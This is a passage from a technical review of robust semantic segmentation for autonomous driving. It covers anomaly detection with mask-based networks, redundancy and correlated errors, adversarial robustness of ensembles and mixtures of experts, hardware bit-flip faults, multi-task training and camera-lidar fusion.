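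loss = Σ max(0, α − RbA(x))², summed over the pasted pixels x

They set α to 5. Since RbA is never above zero, the loss cannot reach zero, and training keeps pushing the known-class scores down. This probably explains why they found that any positive α works. They updated only the layers that produce the masks and classes, which contain 0.21% of the parameters, using 300 COCO images.

The table lists results on SegmentMeIfYouCan from papers by Ackermann and Sakaridis and by Nayal and colleagues, and from the Mask2Anomaly study discussed below. Each cell contains average precision, then FPR95, both in per cent. DenseHybrid is a per-pixel method included for comparison.

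| Method | Change to Mask2Former | Anomalies, no outlier training | Anomalies, with outlier training | Obstacles, no outlier training | Obstacles, with outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid | Not applicable | 51.5 / 33.2 | 78.0 / 9.8 | – | 87.1 / 0.2 |
| EAM | Reads output | 76.3 / 93.9 | 93.8 / 4.1 | – | – |
| RbA | Reads output | 86.1 / 15.9 | 90.9 / 11.6 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
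| Maskomaly | Reads output | 93.4 / 6.9 | – | – | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | New attention | – | 88.7 / 14.6 | – | 93.3 / 0.2 |

The label "Reads output" refers only to the score, since outlier training also changes the weights of EAM and RbA. Nayal and colleagues also shortened the transformer decoder from nine layers to one. For RbA with outlier training, Ackermann and Sakaridis list a better result on the anomaly track (94.5% and 4.6%), presumably from another version of the method.

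Outlier training raised average precision by 26 points for DenseHybrid but by only five for RbA, which suggests that mask-based networks depend less on outlier data. This may not hold for all of them, because EAM, which is also mask-based, wrongly flagged 94% of ordinary pixels at 95% recall on the anomaly track when trained without outliers.

Part of the gain from outlier training may come from showing the network objects that resemble the test anomalies. COCO contains zebras, cows and bears, and the test anomalies also include animals. Learning to reject a pasted zebra helps a network reject other animals, but perhaps not a roll of carpet.

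The results also depend on which objects developers paste. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) trained their network, Mask2Anomaly, with two random sets of 300 COCO images. On the real hazards of Fishyscapes, FPR95 was 9.5% with one set and 13.5% with the other, while average precision hardly changed. DenseHybrid's FPR95 varied more, at 8.9% and 18.4%.

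### Attention to the background

Mask2Anomaly changes the decoder. In Mask2Former, each attention layer lets a query use only the positions where its previous mask was at least 0.5. This helps the query refine its own region, but an object outside every region may contribute nothing to any query. Rai and colleagues add a second attention step over the remaining positions:

X_out = softmax(M_F + QKᵀ)V + softmax(M_B + QKᵀ)V + X_in

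Q contains the queries, and K and V contain the keys and values computed from the image. M_F is 0 inside a query's region and −∞ outside it, which removes the outside positions from the weighted average. M_B does the reverse. The two averages are separate, so strong matches in the foreground cannot reduce the weight given to the background. Rai and colleagues call this global masked attention.

They isolated the change on Fishyscapes validation photographs without outlier training. All figures are percentages, and mIoU refers to Cityscapes.

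| Attention | mIoU | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at once | 76.4 | 20.3 | 89.4 |
| Own region only | 77.4 | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Own region and background separately | 80.5 | 32.4 | 26.0 |

Attention over the whole image can also use the background, but its FPR95 is no better than Mask2Former's. So if the new attention causes the improvement, keeping the two averages separate must matter. The encoder may also have contributed, because Rai and colleagues froze one pretrained by self-supervision. This left 23 million trainable parameters, compared with the 44 million they list for the Mask2Former baseline. The new attention increases computation per image by 14%.

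Two further steps complete Mask2Anomaly. One is training on pasted COCO objects. The other is a filter that sets the anomaly score to zero in regions labelled as sky, buildings or other "stuff" without countable parts, except road. Removing one component at a time gave these results on the same photographs:

| Version | Average precision (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 69.4 | 9.5 |
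| Without global masked attention | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| Without outlier training | 35.1 | 87.1 |
| Without the filter | 69.0 | 24.1 |

Outlier training therefore contributes more to the final result than the change in architecture. Without outlier training, the filter appears harmful, because attention alone had an FPR95 of 26.0%. The filter probably deletes parts of unknown objects that the network has labelled as stuff, as it would a suitcase labelled as pavement. The threshold would then have to fall very low to recover 95% of the unknown objects' pixels.

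On the hidden Fishyscapes test set of real hazards, Mask2Anomaly reached an average precision of 46.0% and an FPR95 of 4.4%. DenseHybrid did slightly better, with 47.1% and 4.0%. On the part with pasted objects, which resembles the images used for outlier training, Mask2Anomaly led in average precision, with 95.2% to DenseHybrid's 80.2%. Mask2Anomaly's clearest advantage was in detecting whole obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, where its mean F1 score was 69.8%, compared with 50.7% for DenseHybrid and 4.8% for an unmodified Mask2Former.

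### The effect on ordinary segmentation

Fine-tuning for RbA left mIoU on Cityscapes almost unchanged, at 82.2%. When Nayal and colleagues applied two per-pixel training methods to the same Mask2Former, mIoU fell to 80.3% with DenseHybrid and 75.3% with PEBAL.

The complete Mask2Anomaly scored 78.9%, about 1.5 points above the Mask2Former baseline. Most of that gain comes from one class, truck, whose IoU rose from 58.7% to 79.6%. IoU fell from 69.3% to 62.7% for riders, by almost three points for bicycles and by almost one point for people. Differences between training runs may explain some of this, but a higher average is not very reassuring if the network labels cyclists less accurately.

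These scores also leave out how false alarms reduce accuracy on known classes. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, sets the anomaly threshold to reach 95% recall and then recomputes IoU for the known classes, counting errors caused by the anomaly detector. The recomputed IoU is the relevant figure for a car that has to recognise people and flag unknown objects at the same time. On StreetHazards, a simulated driving dataset, the method's IoU fell from 72.3% to 59.8%, and DenseHybrid's fell from 63.0% to 45.8%.

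### Adding language

Newer methods use encoders that learned to match images with text. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, add text to a trained Mask2Anomaly network because the network often gives high anomaly scores to trees and sky. Their method, MMRAS+, uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to turn the Cityscapes class names into vectors. It compares these vectors with the image features and combines the result with Mask2Anomaly's class scores. Stronger support for "tree" should then lower a tree's anomaly score.

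Text raised average precision slightly on the older collection of road anomalies, from 79.7% to 82.5%, and a further averaging step raised it to 82.7%. FPR95 stayed at 13.35% throughout. Text made no measurable difference on either SegmentMeIfYouCan validation set, where the results match those of the largest class score from the same network to two decimal places.

The Fishyscapes results are hard to use. Gao and colleagues report an average precision of 1.0% for Mask2Anomaly on the real hazards, whereas Rai and colleagues report 69.4% on the same validation set. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 1.2% reported for MMRAS+ is weak evidence of how well the method works.

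MMRAS+ uses only the names of known classes, so it can flag a sofa but not identify it. Open-vocabulary segmentation can add "sofa" to the list of names without new pixel labels. The network compares the features at each position with the text vector of every listed name, refines the comparisons, and chooses the best match. Identifying objects allows a car to respond differently to a plastic bag than to a concrete block, which an anomaly score alone does not allow.

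Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, trained networks on seven Cityscapes classes and evaluated them on four road-scene datasets with 58 classes in total, including animals, traffic cones and construction vehicles. Under unfamiliar conditions, the match between image and text becomes noisy. For example, the response to "sky" spreads over regions without sky. Their method, S²-Corr, passes information from position to position and learns to discard what is unreliable.

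S²-Corr reached an average mIoU of 53.2%, compared with 50.0% for the earlier CAT-Seg using the same encoder. It scored 62.0% and 61.7% on the two datasets where an image generator had added objects to real photographs, but only 41.9% on real roadworks, which are closer to what a car will encounter. The class lists differ, so the generated objects may not explain the gap.

The broader vocabulary also lowers accuracy on ordinary classes. With the usual 19 classes, S²-Corr scored 54.3% on the bad-weather images of ACDC, while the newer closed-set networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested scored 59% to 63%. The comparison is uneven because those networks had learned all 19 classes from labelled pixels. Longer lists of class names are feasible, since a smaller S²-Corr network processed 26 reduced-size images per second with 19 names and 18 images per second with 150 names.

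The benchmark measures whether a network can pick the correct label from a list that includes it. Nobody can list every object that might appear on the road, and a network may give an unlisted object the closest available label without warning. Open-vocabulary segmentation reduces the number of unknown objects, but a system still needs to detect the rest.

### Unknown objects that remain undetected

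The most serious failure occurs when the mask of a known class covers the unknown object. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than half of the unknown-object pixels in the real Fishyscapes photographs lay inside masks of known classes. If the road mask has a value of 0.90 on a cardboard box, the example network gives the box an RbA score of about −0.7, close to the −0.75 of ordinary road. This can happen even if the box resembles no known class, because the road query's mask only has to include it.

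Rai and colleagues also show cases where Mask2Anomaly misses tiny objects. Its transformer decoder receives features on grids at least eight times coarser than the image, so a box eight pixels wide may occupy a single position, and outlier training does not restore the lost detail.

Larger unknown objects can be difficult too. Rai and colleagues removed the labels of 20% of the countable object classes in COCO and had the network find each object separately. The recognition score, an F1 score for whole objects, was 60.8% for known classes and 19.1% for unknown ones. COCO scenes are more varied than road scenes, so these figures do not predict performance in traffic.

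The network may also reject things it should know. Mask2Anomaly flags potholes as foreign objects, and its FPR95 of 14.6% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track means that it wrongly flags about one in seven ordinary pixels when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous ones. Rare known classes are probably at particular risk, since the queries for trains, trucks and buses work less well alone. A bus seen from an unusual angle may get only weak scores from every query, much as an unknown object such as a sofa would.

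## Redundant networks and mixtures of experts

When a segmentation network labels an unknown object as a known class, its output gives no warning, but a second network might label the object differently. Engineers often install critical parts in threes and use the majority output. For segmentation, that means running three networks on the same image and giving each pixel the label that at least two of them predict.

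If each network mislabels a share p of the pixels and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on this share:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three networks each misclassify 10% of pixels and their errors are independent, two of them are wrong on 2.7% of pixels and all three on 0.1%, so a majority vote fails on 2.8%. If all three fail on the same pixels, the vote is still wrong on 10%, and running three networks in the car is no more reliable than running one.

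### Why networks fail together

Real networks fall between these extremes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic describe the range with the correlation ρ between two networks' errors in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021). It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

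If two networks each misclassify 10% of pixels (p = 10%) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of pixels, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Majority voting with a third network can't correct these pixels, because two of the three votes are wrong. Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If each network fails once in a million cases, a correlation of 0.01 makes a joint failure about 10,000 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

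Correlated failures undermine one of the main reasons for redundancy, making safety easier to prove. On their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing a perception system to be safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent systems would need about 52 million, because each could have a much higher failure rate. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the figure rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

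The measured correlations were far above 0.01. They came from pairs of small image classifiers trained on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66. Different starting weights or an extra layer in one network made almost no difference, although adding a layer is a much smaller change than replacing a convolutional encoder with a transformer.

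Even the benefit of separate data is uncertain, because accuracy also fell, from 72% to 66% on CIFAR-10. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half the images, but if so, a network's accuracy shouldn't depend on which half its partner saw. The networks with separate data may have had fewer images, in which case some of the drop in correlation reflects weaker training.

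The two networks were more likely to make the same errors when they were confident. The correlation between their errors was 0.99 to 1.0 in the eighth of the images where they were most certain, and 0.23 to 0.45 in the eighth where they were least certain. A vote therefore mostly corrects errors that low confidence would have flagged anyway. An extra loss term could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

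Segmentation networks also share other causes of failure. Two networks that start from DINOv2 inherit the same features and the same gaps in them. Networks trained on Cityscapes also learn the same labelling mistakes. *Identification of Spurious Labels in Machine Learning Data Sets Using N Version Validation* (Mues and Howar, 2020) looks for such mistakes by comparing the majority vote of several networks with the human labels, pixel by pixel. This can expose occasional slips, but if annotators made the same mistake throughout, the networks will probably have learned it and will agree with the label. Voting also cannot produce a label, such as "sofa", that none of the networks has as a class.

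Votes from a single network are even less independent. In an experiment in *Tokenizing Semantic Segmentation with Run Length Encoding* (2026), one network labelled overlapping patches of an image. Giving each pixel its most frequent label produced slightly worse masks than keeping its label from the last patch.

### A student that keeps changing

Designers can try to protect redundant networks against an attacker by making them differ. In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019) combine a fixed teacher network, a fixed student and a second student that keeps adapting.

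In teacher-student training, also called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A common loss is:

loss = loss on the labels + λ · KL( softmax(z_T / τ), softmax(z_S / τ) )

Here z_T and z_S are the teacher and student logits, KL is the divergence between the two distributions, and λ is a weight. The temperature τ softens the probabilities. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities. The second term needs no human labels, so training could in principle continue on the road.

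A student that copies its teacher closely is likely to fail under the same attacks. Bär and colleagues therefore add a loss called inverse feature matching. Ordinary feature matching rewards a student for computing the same intermediate features as its teacher, while the inverse loss rewards different features so that the student learns another way to predict similar labels. On Cityscapes, with attacks computed on the fixed student, the share of clean mIoU that remained under attack rose from about 35% to about 80%.

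A year later, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution and Majority Vote* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2020) used a layer-specific loss and combined the three networks by majority vote. This loss improved the adapting student's mIoU by more than 20 points over earlier work. Under the strongest attacks, the system scored about 50% instead of 1% to 2%, and its score on clean images stayed at about 75.7%.

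The vote works if an attack defeats only one network, because the other two can outvote it. Bär and colleagues report that the system almost always matches the best network that was not attacked. If so, even that network scored only about 50% on the altered images, which means the attack did considerable damage to networks it wasn't designed for.

The 2019 results also depend on the attacker knowing only the fixed networks. Someone who copies a car's software gets the teacher and the fixed student but not the current weights of the adapting student. This hinders the attacker, but Arnab and colleagues found that a similar defense, random JPEG compression, lost most of its benefit once the attacker accounted for it. An attack designed to work on many possible versions of the adapting student would be a harder test.

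Continuous adaptation also complicates safety approval, because the network on the road is no longer the one the developers tested. A long drive through fog could change it in ways nobody has checked. The fixed networks limit the harm as long as they agree with each other.

### Mixtures of experts

A vote gives every network the same influence in every scene. A mixture of experts adds a small network, the gate, which looks at each image and decides how much each expert should count:

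s(c,x) = Σ g(i) · s(i,c,x), summed over the experts i

Here s(i,c,x) is expert i's score for class c at pixel x, and g(i) is its weight, which comes from a softmax.

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) tested this design on the A2D2 driving dataset. They trained one expert on 6,132 urban images and another on 6,132 highway images. The gate, which has one convolutional and two fully connected layers, receives the features of both experts. The simple version gives each expert one weight for the whole image, and the classwise version gives it a separate weight for each of the 38 classes. Either version can have an extra convolution after the weighted sum.

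They compared the mixtures with a single network trained on both kinds of road, and with ensembles that take either the mean or the maximum of the same two experts' class probabilities. They tested a one-step attack, a ten-step attack, and a universal attack that uses one pattern for the entire dataset. All were limited to 0.05, or about 13 colour levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The table shows mIoU in per cent.

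| Design | Clean | One step | Ten steps | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, ensemble (mean) | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepLabv3+, ensemble (maximum) | 40.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, mixture, simple gate | 42.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, mixture, classwise gate and convolution | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| FRRN, single network | 50.3 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
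| FRRN, ensemble (maximum) | 45.6 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| FRRN, mixture, classwise gate and convolution | 50.9 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that mixtures are more robust than ensembles in most cases. The best mixture led clearly under the one-step attack with DeepLabv3+, but under the universal attack, all eight mixtures they built scored below the single network of the same type. The maximum ensemble also beat all four mixtures under the universal attack with FRRN, an older convolutional network that keeps a full-resolution stream of features.

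The universal pattern reduced the mIoU of the most robust DeepLabv3+ mixture to 1.1%, while a ten-step attack tailored to each image reduced it to 2.8%. A well-executed tailored attack should do at least as much damage as any single pattern within the same limit, since it could use that pattern. The ten-step result therefore overstates the mixture's robustness, possibly because of gradient masking. Both mIoU values are too low for the network to be useful for driving.

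The ensembles were also a weak baseline. The highway expert scored only 20.5% on the combined test images, and averaging gives it half the influence even on city streets. An ensemble of two networks that were both trained on all the training images would be a fairer comparison. The mixture's better clean score also requires running both encoders on every image, because the gate needs the features of both experts.

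### The gate as a point of failure

Suppose the urban expert gives a pixel a score of 4 for person and 2 for road, and the highway expert gives it 0 and 5. With gate weights of 0.8 and 0.2, person wins by 3.2 to 2.6. With equal weights, road wins by 3.5 to 2, so the gate weights alone can change the predicted class. A simple gate applies the same two weights to the whole image, so a poor choice of weights can affect every pixel on which the experts disagree.

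If both experts rank "person" first, the simple gate does too, because it takes a weighted average of their scores. A classwise gate may not, because it can favour one expert for "person" and the other for "road". For example, one expert might give person 5 and road 4, and the other person 2 and road 1. If the gate takes the person score entirely from the second expert and the road score entirely from the first, road wins by 4 to 2. An extra convolution after the sum can also change which class ranks first. The most accurate mixtures in the study therefore offer the weakest guarantee of keeping a class that both experts rank first.

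The gate also uses the experts' own features as input, so anything that distorts those features, whether an attack or fog, affects the gate too. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked each mixture as a whole, so their results don't show how often the gate caused the errors. A developer could test this by holding the weights the gate assigns to the experts at their values for the clean image during an attack, and measuring how much accuracy returns.

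### Ensembles and their distillation

Even when a second network can't correct an error, disagreement between the two can reveal it. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting points. The ensemble averages their probabilities and measures disagreement as:

D = H(average of p(m)) − average of H(p(m)), taken over the networks m

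H is again the entropy. If two networks both give a pixel 50% road and 50% pavement, the average is 50/50 and D is zero, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. If one network gives 100% road and the other 100% pavement, the average is still 50/50, but D is 0.69, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

Shared errors limit this signal just as they limit voting. If every network confidently labels a sofa as road, D is close to zero. Disagreement also isn't automatically a better warning than softmax entropy, as the Monte Carlo dropout results from Brosch and colleagues showed, although those results didn't involve separately trained networks.

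The other drawback is computation, since five copies of SegFormer-B5 have 424 million parameters and need five times the computation of one. Distillation can reduce this to a single run by training one student on the ensemble's average output. But the average is the same for both pixels in the example, so the student learns that the label is uncertain without learning why. A student with a Dirichlet output layer can keep the distinction if it is trained on each network's output instead of the average. It then learns to predict a narrow distribution where the networks agree and a wide one where they disagree.

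The student can learn only from the networks' disagreement on its training images. Networks that all fit Cityscapes closely may disagree very little on those images, even if they would disagree on a snowy road. Because distillation needs no human labels, developers can add unlabelled pictures of snow, fog and foreign streets. For an object in none of the training images, the student's uncertainty is an extrapolation, whereas a full ensemble can compare each network's prediction for that object.

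### How a flipped bit reaches the label map

Redundancy works much better against hardware faults. Radiation can change a stored bit, but a particle that hits one copy of a weight is unlikely to hit the same bit in another. Even identical copies therefore fail almost independently, although three identical networks would be useless against a misleading image.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, simulated such faults in a 31-million-parameter U-Net that segments driving scenes from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelength bands than ordinary photographs. They flipped one bit at a time, 155,000 times in all, and counted the pixels whose label changed in ten test images.

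The damage depends on which bit flips. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its order of magnitude, and 23 bits for the remaining digits:

| Stored value | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest digit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.5 | Highest exponent bit | NaN ("not a number") |

Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through later layers until the whole label map is wrong. The most sensitive parameters were the scaling factors of batch normalisation, many of which lie between 1 and 2. ReLU removes many other faults by turning large negative values into zero. In a U-Net, faults in the early encoder layers often reach the output because features from those layers go straight to the decoder, while faults in the deepest layers rarely do.

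The effect is clearest in the last layer, which adds a constant, the bias, to each class score. If the highest exponent bit of a bias flips, the network assigns that class to every pixel if the bias is positive and to none if it is negative. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated that between 0% and 84% of labels would change, depending on the class. Even a small change can be harmful, since a fault that erased every pedestrian might affect less than 1% of pixels.

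Estimates of how often bits flip vary widely. The study cites a 10% chance per month for a network with more than 10 million parameters. It also assumes 20 faults per billion hours for each megabit of memory. At that rate, the version with 8-bit weights would have one flip in about 24 years of operation, and a million cars running at once would have about five flips an hour in total.

### Protecting the weights and limiting activations

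Storing the weights as 8-bit integers barely changed accuracy and makes the network more robust, because integers can't become infinite or NaN. The biases, which remain 32-bit integers, are then the sensitive part. Since they make up a tiny share of the parameters, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues recommend keeping two or three copies of only the biases. Pruning removed 99% of the parameters, which made a bit flip more likely to cause an error, but flips are also less likely to occur in the smaller memory.

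They also shifted vulnerable weights slightly, so that a single flip could no longer fill the exponent. In the original network, this reduced the share of labels changed by faults in the highest exponent bit of those weights from 7.8% to 0.7%, but for one other bit the share rose from 5.5% to 10.0%. A stronger setting of the same method lowered the network's overall IoU from 95% to 9% even without faults.

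Another remedy changes the architecture by limiting the activations, the values that pass between layers. Developers record each layer's normal range and then clip anything outside it:

clipped(a) = min(max(a, lower limit), upper limit)

In the U-Net's last layer, values normally lie between −6.8 and 11.8. If the layer clips values to this range, a faulty score of 10³⁸ becomes 11.8. That may still be the highest score at the pixel, so clipping in the last layer may not restore the right label. Clipping should help more in earlier layers, where it can stop one huge value from dominating later computations. A NaN is neither above nor below any limit, so the layer has to check for it separately.

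Ranger restricts activation values in selected layers, ClipAct suppresses abnormally large ones, and FitAct sets a separate limit for each neuron, which adds about 6% to training time. ClipAct and FitAct were designed for image classifiers. A segmentation network must also preserve small objects, and limits recorded on ordinary scenes might clip the strong response to an unusual one. Developers therefore need to test the limits on rare objects and bad weather as well as on injected faults.

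Any of these protections may fail against deliberate tampering. The study cites an attack that made an image classifier malfunction by flipping only 13 bits out of 93 million. An attacker who can write to memory can also change every copy of a weight in the same way, so the copies fail together.

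## Depth, other sensors and earlier frames as added evidence

A majority vote among three copies of a network can correct an error caused by a flipped bit in one copy, but all three receive the same image. If glare hides a pedestrian in that image, none of the copies can recover the person. Additional evidence can come from another sensor, from earlier frames of the same camera, or from the scene's shape, which a network can learn by predicting depth.

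### Depth as a second task

Hammam's network is a multi-task network because it predicts depth and labels from one encoder. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that training a network on several tasks makes it harder to attack.

They measure vulnerability by the length of the loss gradient. For an attacker who targets M tasks at once, the relevant gradient is the average of the M separate ones. A pixel change that increases the error in depth may reduce the error in segmentation, so the gradients partly cancel. If every pair of task gradients has the same correlation ρ, their result simplifies to

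vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1) · ρ) / M)

With three unrelated tasks, vulnerability is 58% of that for a single task. If the correlation between the tasks is 0.5, it is 82%, and if the correlation is 1, the extra tasks don't reduce vulnerability.

The argument assumes that the attacker wants to fool every task and that the gradients are similar in size. Someone who wants to erase a pedestrian from the label map can ignore depth and follow only the segmentation gradient. The gradients can also differ a lot in size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, summed the losses of three tasks on indoor scenes and found that the resulting attack behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone. If one gradient dominates like this, the others can cancel little of it.

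Mao and colleagues also tested attacks on one task at a time, with colour changes limited to four levels. On reduced Cityscapes images, adding a second task raised segmentation mIoU under attack by 1.2 points, or by 2.4 points when combined with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a 100-step attack cut the single-task network's mIoU from 48.6% to 10.2%, so a gain of 1.2 points makes little practical difference. The gains were larger on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, where each of ten second tasks improved segmentation robustness, by between 3% and 45% in relative terms. Depth helped most, raising the score under attack from 13% to about 19%.

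The gain did not hold up well in a broader test. *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 935 multi-task networks on Taskonomy. It confirmed the benefit for attacks with a limited L2 length, but found no reliable benefit when the limit applied to each colour value or exceeded four levels. Results were worse with the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 encoders, where 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task.

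Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. Giving vulnerable tasks less weight in training seemed to help greatly, until they tested it with attacks that adapted to the weights. Choosing the tasks carefully did improve robustness. *GAT* (2023) reports gains from combining extra tasks with adversarial training, but the experiments used chest X-rays and small photographs and did not cover segmentation.

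Depth might still be useful as a cross-check, since Mao and colleagues suggest that a car could rely on one task when an attack disrupts the other. As with redundant networks, this works well only if the errors in the two outputs are largely independent, and a shared encoder makes them less so. As the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' networks shared more parameters, attacks on segmentation carried over to the other tasks up to 23 times as strongly.

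### Depth learned from unlabelled video

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, used depth only to train the encoder. Their network needs no depth labels, because it learns from consecutive video frames. One decoder predicts the distance at each pixel of the current frame, while a separate network predicts how the camera moved between frames. Together, these predictions determine where each point should appear in the previous and next frames. The training procedure uses them to rebuild the current frame from its neighbours, and compares the result with the real one:

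loss(i) = min over both neighbours of [ 0.425 · (1 − SSIM(i)) + 0.15 · |colour difference(i)| ]

If the predicted distance is wrong, the rebuilt frame usually doesn't match the real one. SSIM measures how similar the structure of two small image patches is. Taking the minimum error across the neighbouring frames prevents a penalty when an object is hidden in only one of them.

The two decoders train independently, and the encoder receives a weighted sum of their gradients:

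g = (1 − λ) · g(depth) + λ · g(segmentation)

Developers discard the depth decoder after training, so the finished network needs no extra computation. Klingner and colleagues used a ResNet-18 encoder and trained segmentation on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images and depth on 28,937 unlabelled images from KITTI, another German driving dataset. The last three columns show the percentage of clean Cityscapes mIoU that remained under a one-step attack.

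| Training | mIoU Cityscapes (%) | mIoU KITTI (%) | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 63.5 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| With depth, λ = 0.1 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 31.9 | 14.5 |

At eight levels, the mIoU is about 21% instead of 6%. Klingner and colleagues also report an advantage against a multi-step attack and random noise. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of eight levels, the network trained with depth kept 61% of its clean score.

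These gains are much larger than those of Mao and colleagues, but depth may not account for all of them. The second network had also processed thousands of KITTI images that the first had not. When Klingner and colleagues set λ to 1, which stops the depth gradient from reaching the encoder, accuracy stayed above the baseline. The KITTI images still affected the averages that batch normalisation uses. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes at least partly from the variety of the additional data.

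A poor choice of λ can also go unnoticed if the network is tested only on Cityscapes. At λ = 0.9, the network scored 67.7% on Cityscapes but only 29.8% on KITTI, 13 points below the network trained without depth.

It is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a modern encoder. Additional video may help DINOv2 less because of its large-scale pretraining. Mao, Klingner, Ghamizi and their colleagues report tests only on convolutional encoders, and the results for larger ResNets are discouraging.

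### Combining a camera with other sensors

Predicted depth comes from the camera image, so it helps little when darkness hides an obstacle. Lidar needs no daylight because it times the return of its own laser pulses, producing a cloud of points with distances. Radar gives a coarser picture than lidar but works better in fog and also measures speed. An event camera records changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of whole images, which suits fast motion and scenes with both very dark and very bright areas.

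Engineers can combine camera and lidar data at different stages. Early fusion projects the lidar points onto the image and adds distance to the encoder's input as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. The network can then relate colour and distance in fine detail, but if the sensors are slightly misaligned, the two are mismatched from the first layer onwards.

Middle fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and merges the features, for example by adding them or through attention. It tolerates some misalignment between sensors because each feature covers a larger area than a pixel. Late fusion gives each sensor a complete network and combines only the class scores. This makes it easy to ignore a failed sensor, but each network may already have discarded weak clues that would have been convincing together.

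### When the network depends on one sensor

Joint training can leave a fused network unable to use its camera properly. For example, a middle-fusion network might have to choose between person and road at a pixel showing a pedestrian in dark clothes. The person logit minus the road logit is the sum of a camera part and a lidar part. Lidar easily separates an upright figure from flat ground, so its part soon reaches 5 during training, while the camera part is still −1 and favours road. The total of 4 gives person a probability of 98%.

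Training now does little to improve the camera part, because the slope of the standard loss is p − 1, or about −0.02 here. For a network with only the camera, p would be 27% and the slope −0.73, which is about 40 times as strong a training signal. If the lidar later fails and its part drops to zero, the fused network labels the pedestrian as road. A network trained on the camera alone might have learned to recognise the person, so adding a sensor can make a car less safe when that sensor fails.

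A common remedy is to remove sensors at random during training:

minimise over θ: average over images and random m of loss(θ, m(C) · x(C), m(L) · x(L), y)

Here x(C) and x(L) are the camera and lidar data, and each m is 0 or 1. If training removes the lidar data from 20% of the images, the camera encoder has to find the pedestrian without lidar in those cases and receives the full training signal. The network may lose some accuracy when all sensors work, because it has to learn several tasks with the same parameters.

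Developers can also add a gate that gives less weight to a sensor that appears unreliable, but corrupted features can make the gate assign the wrong weights, as in a mixture of experts. Keeping a separate camera-only network as a fallback avoids this problem but requires more computation. A useful test for any of these remedies is to switch off each sensor in turn and compare the fused network with one trained on only the remaining sensors. DeLiVER, a simulated driving dataset, includes sensor failures for such tests.

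Random removal prepares a network for a sensor that sends no data. A faulty sensor may instead send plausible but wrong data, which can be much harder for lidar networks to handle.

### Lidar networks under weather and sensor faults

Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, retrained networks from four families under the same settings. Point-based networks work directly on the measured points. Projection-based networks flatten the scan into an image whose pixels contain distances. Sparse convolutional networks divide space into small cubes (voxels) and process only the occupied ones. What the paper calls "fusion-based" networks combine several of these representations, but they use a single lidar and no camera.

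The networks were trained on clean scans from nuScenes or SemanticKITTI and tested under eight kinds of artificial corruption. Each cell in the table gives the mIoU in per cent, first on nuScenes and then on SemanticKITTI. Crosstalk consists of false points caused by other lidars.

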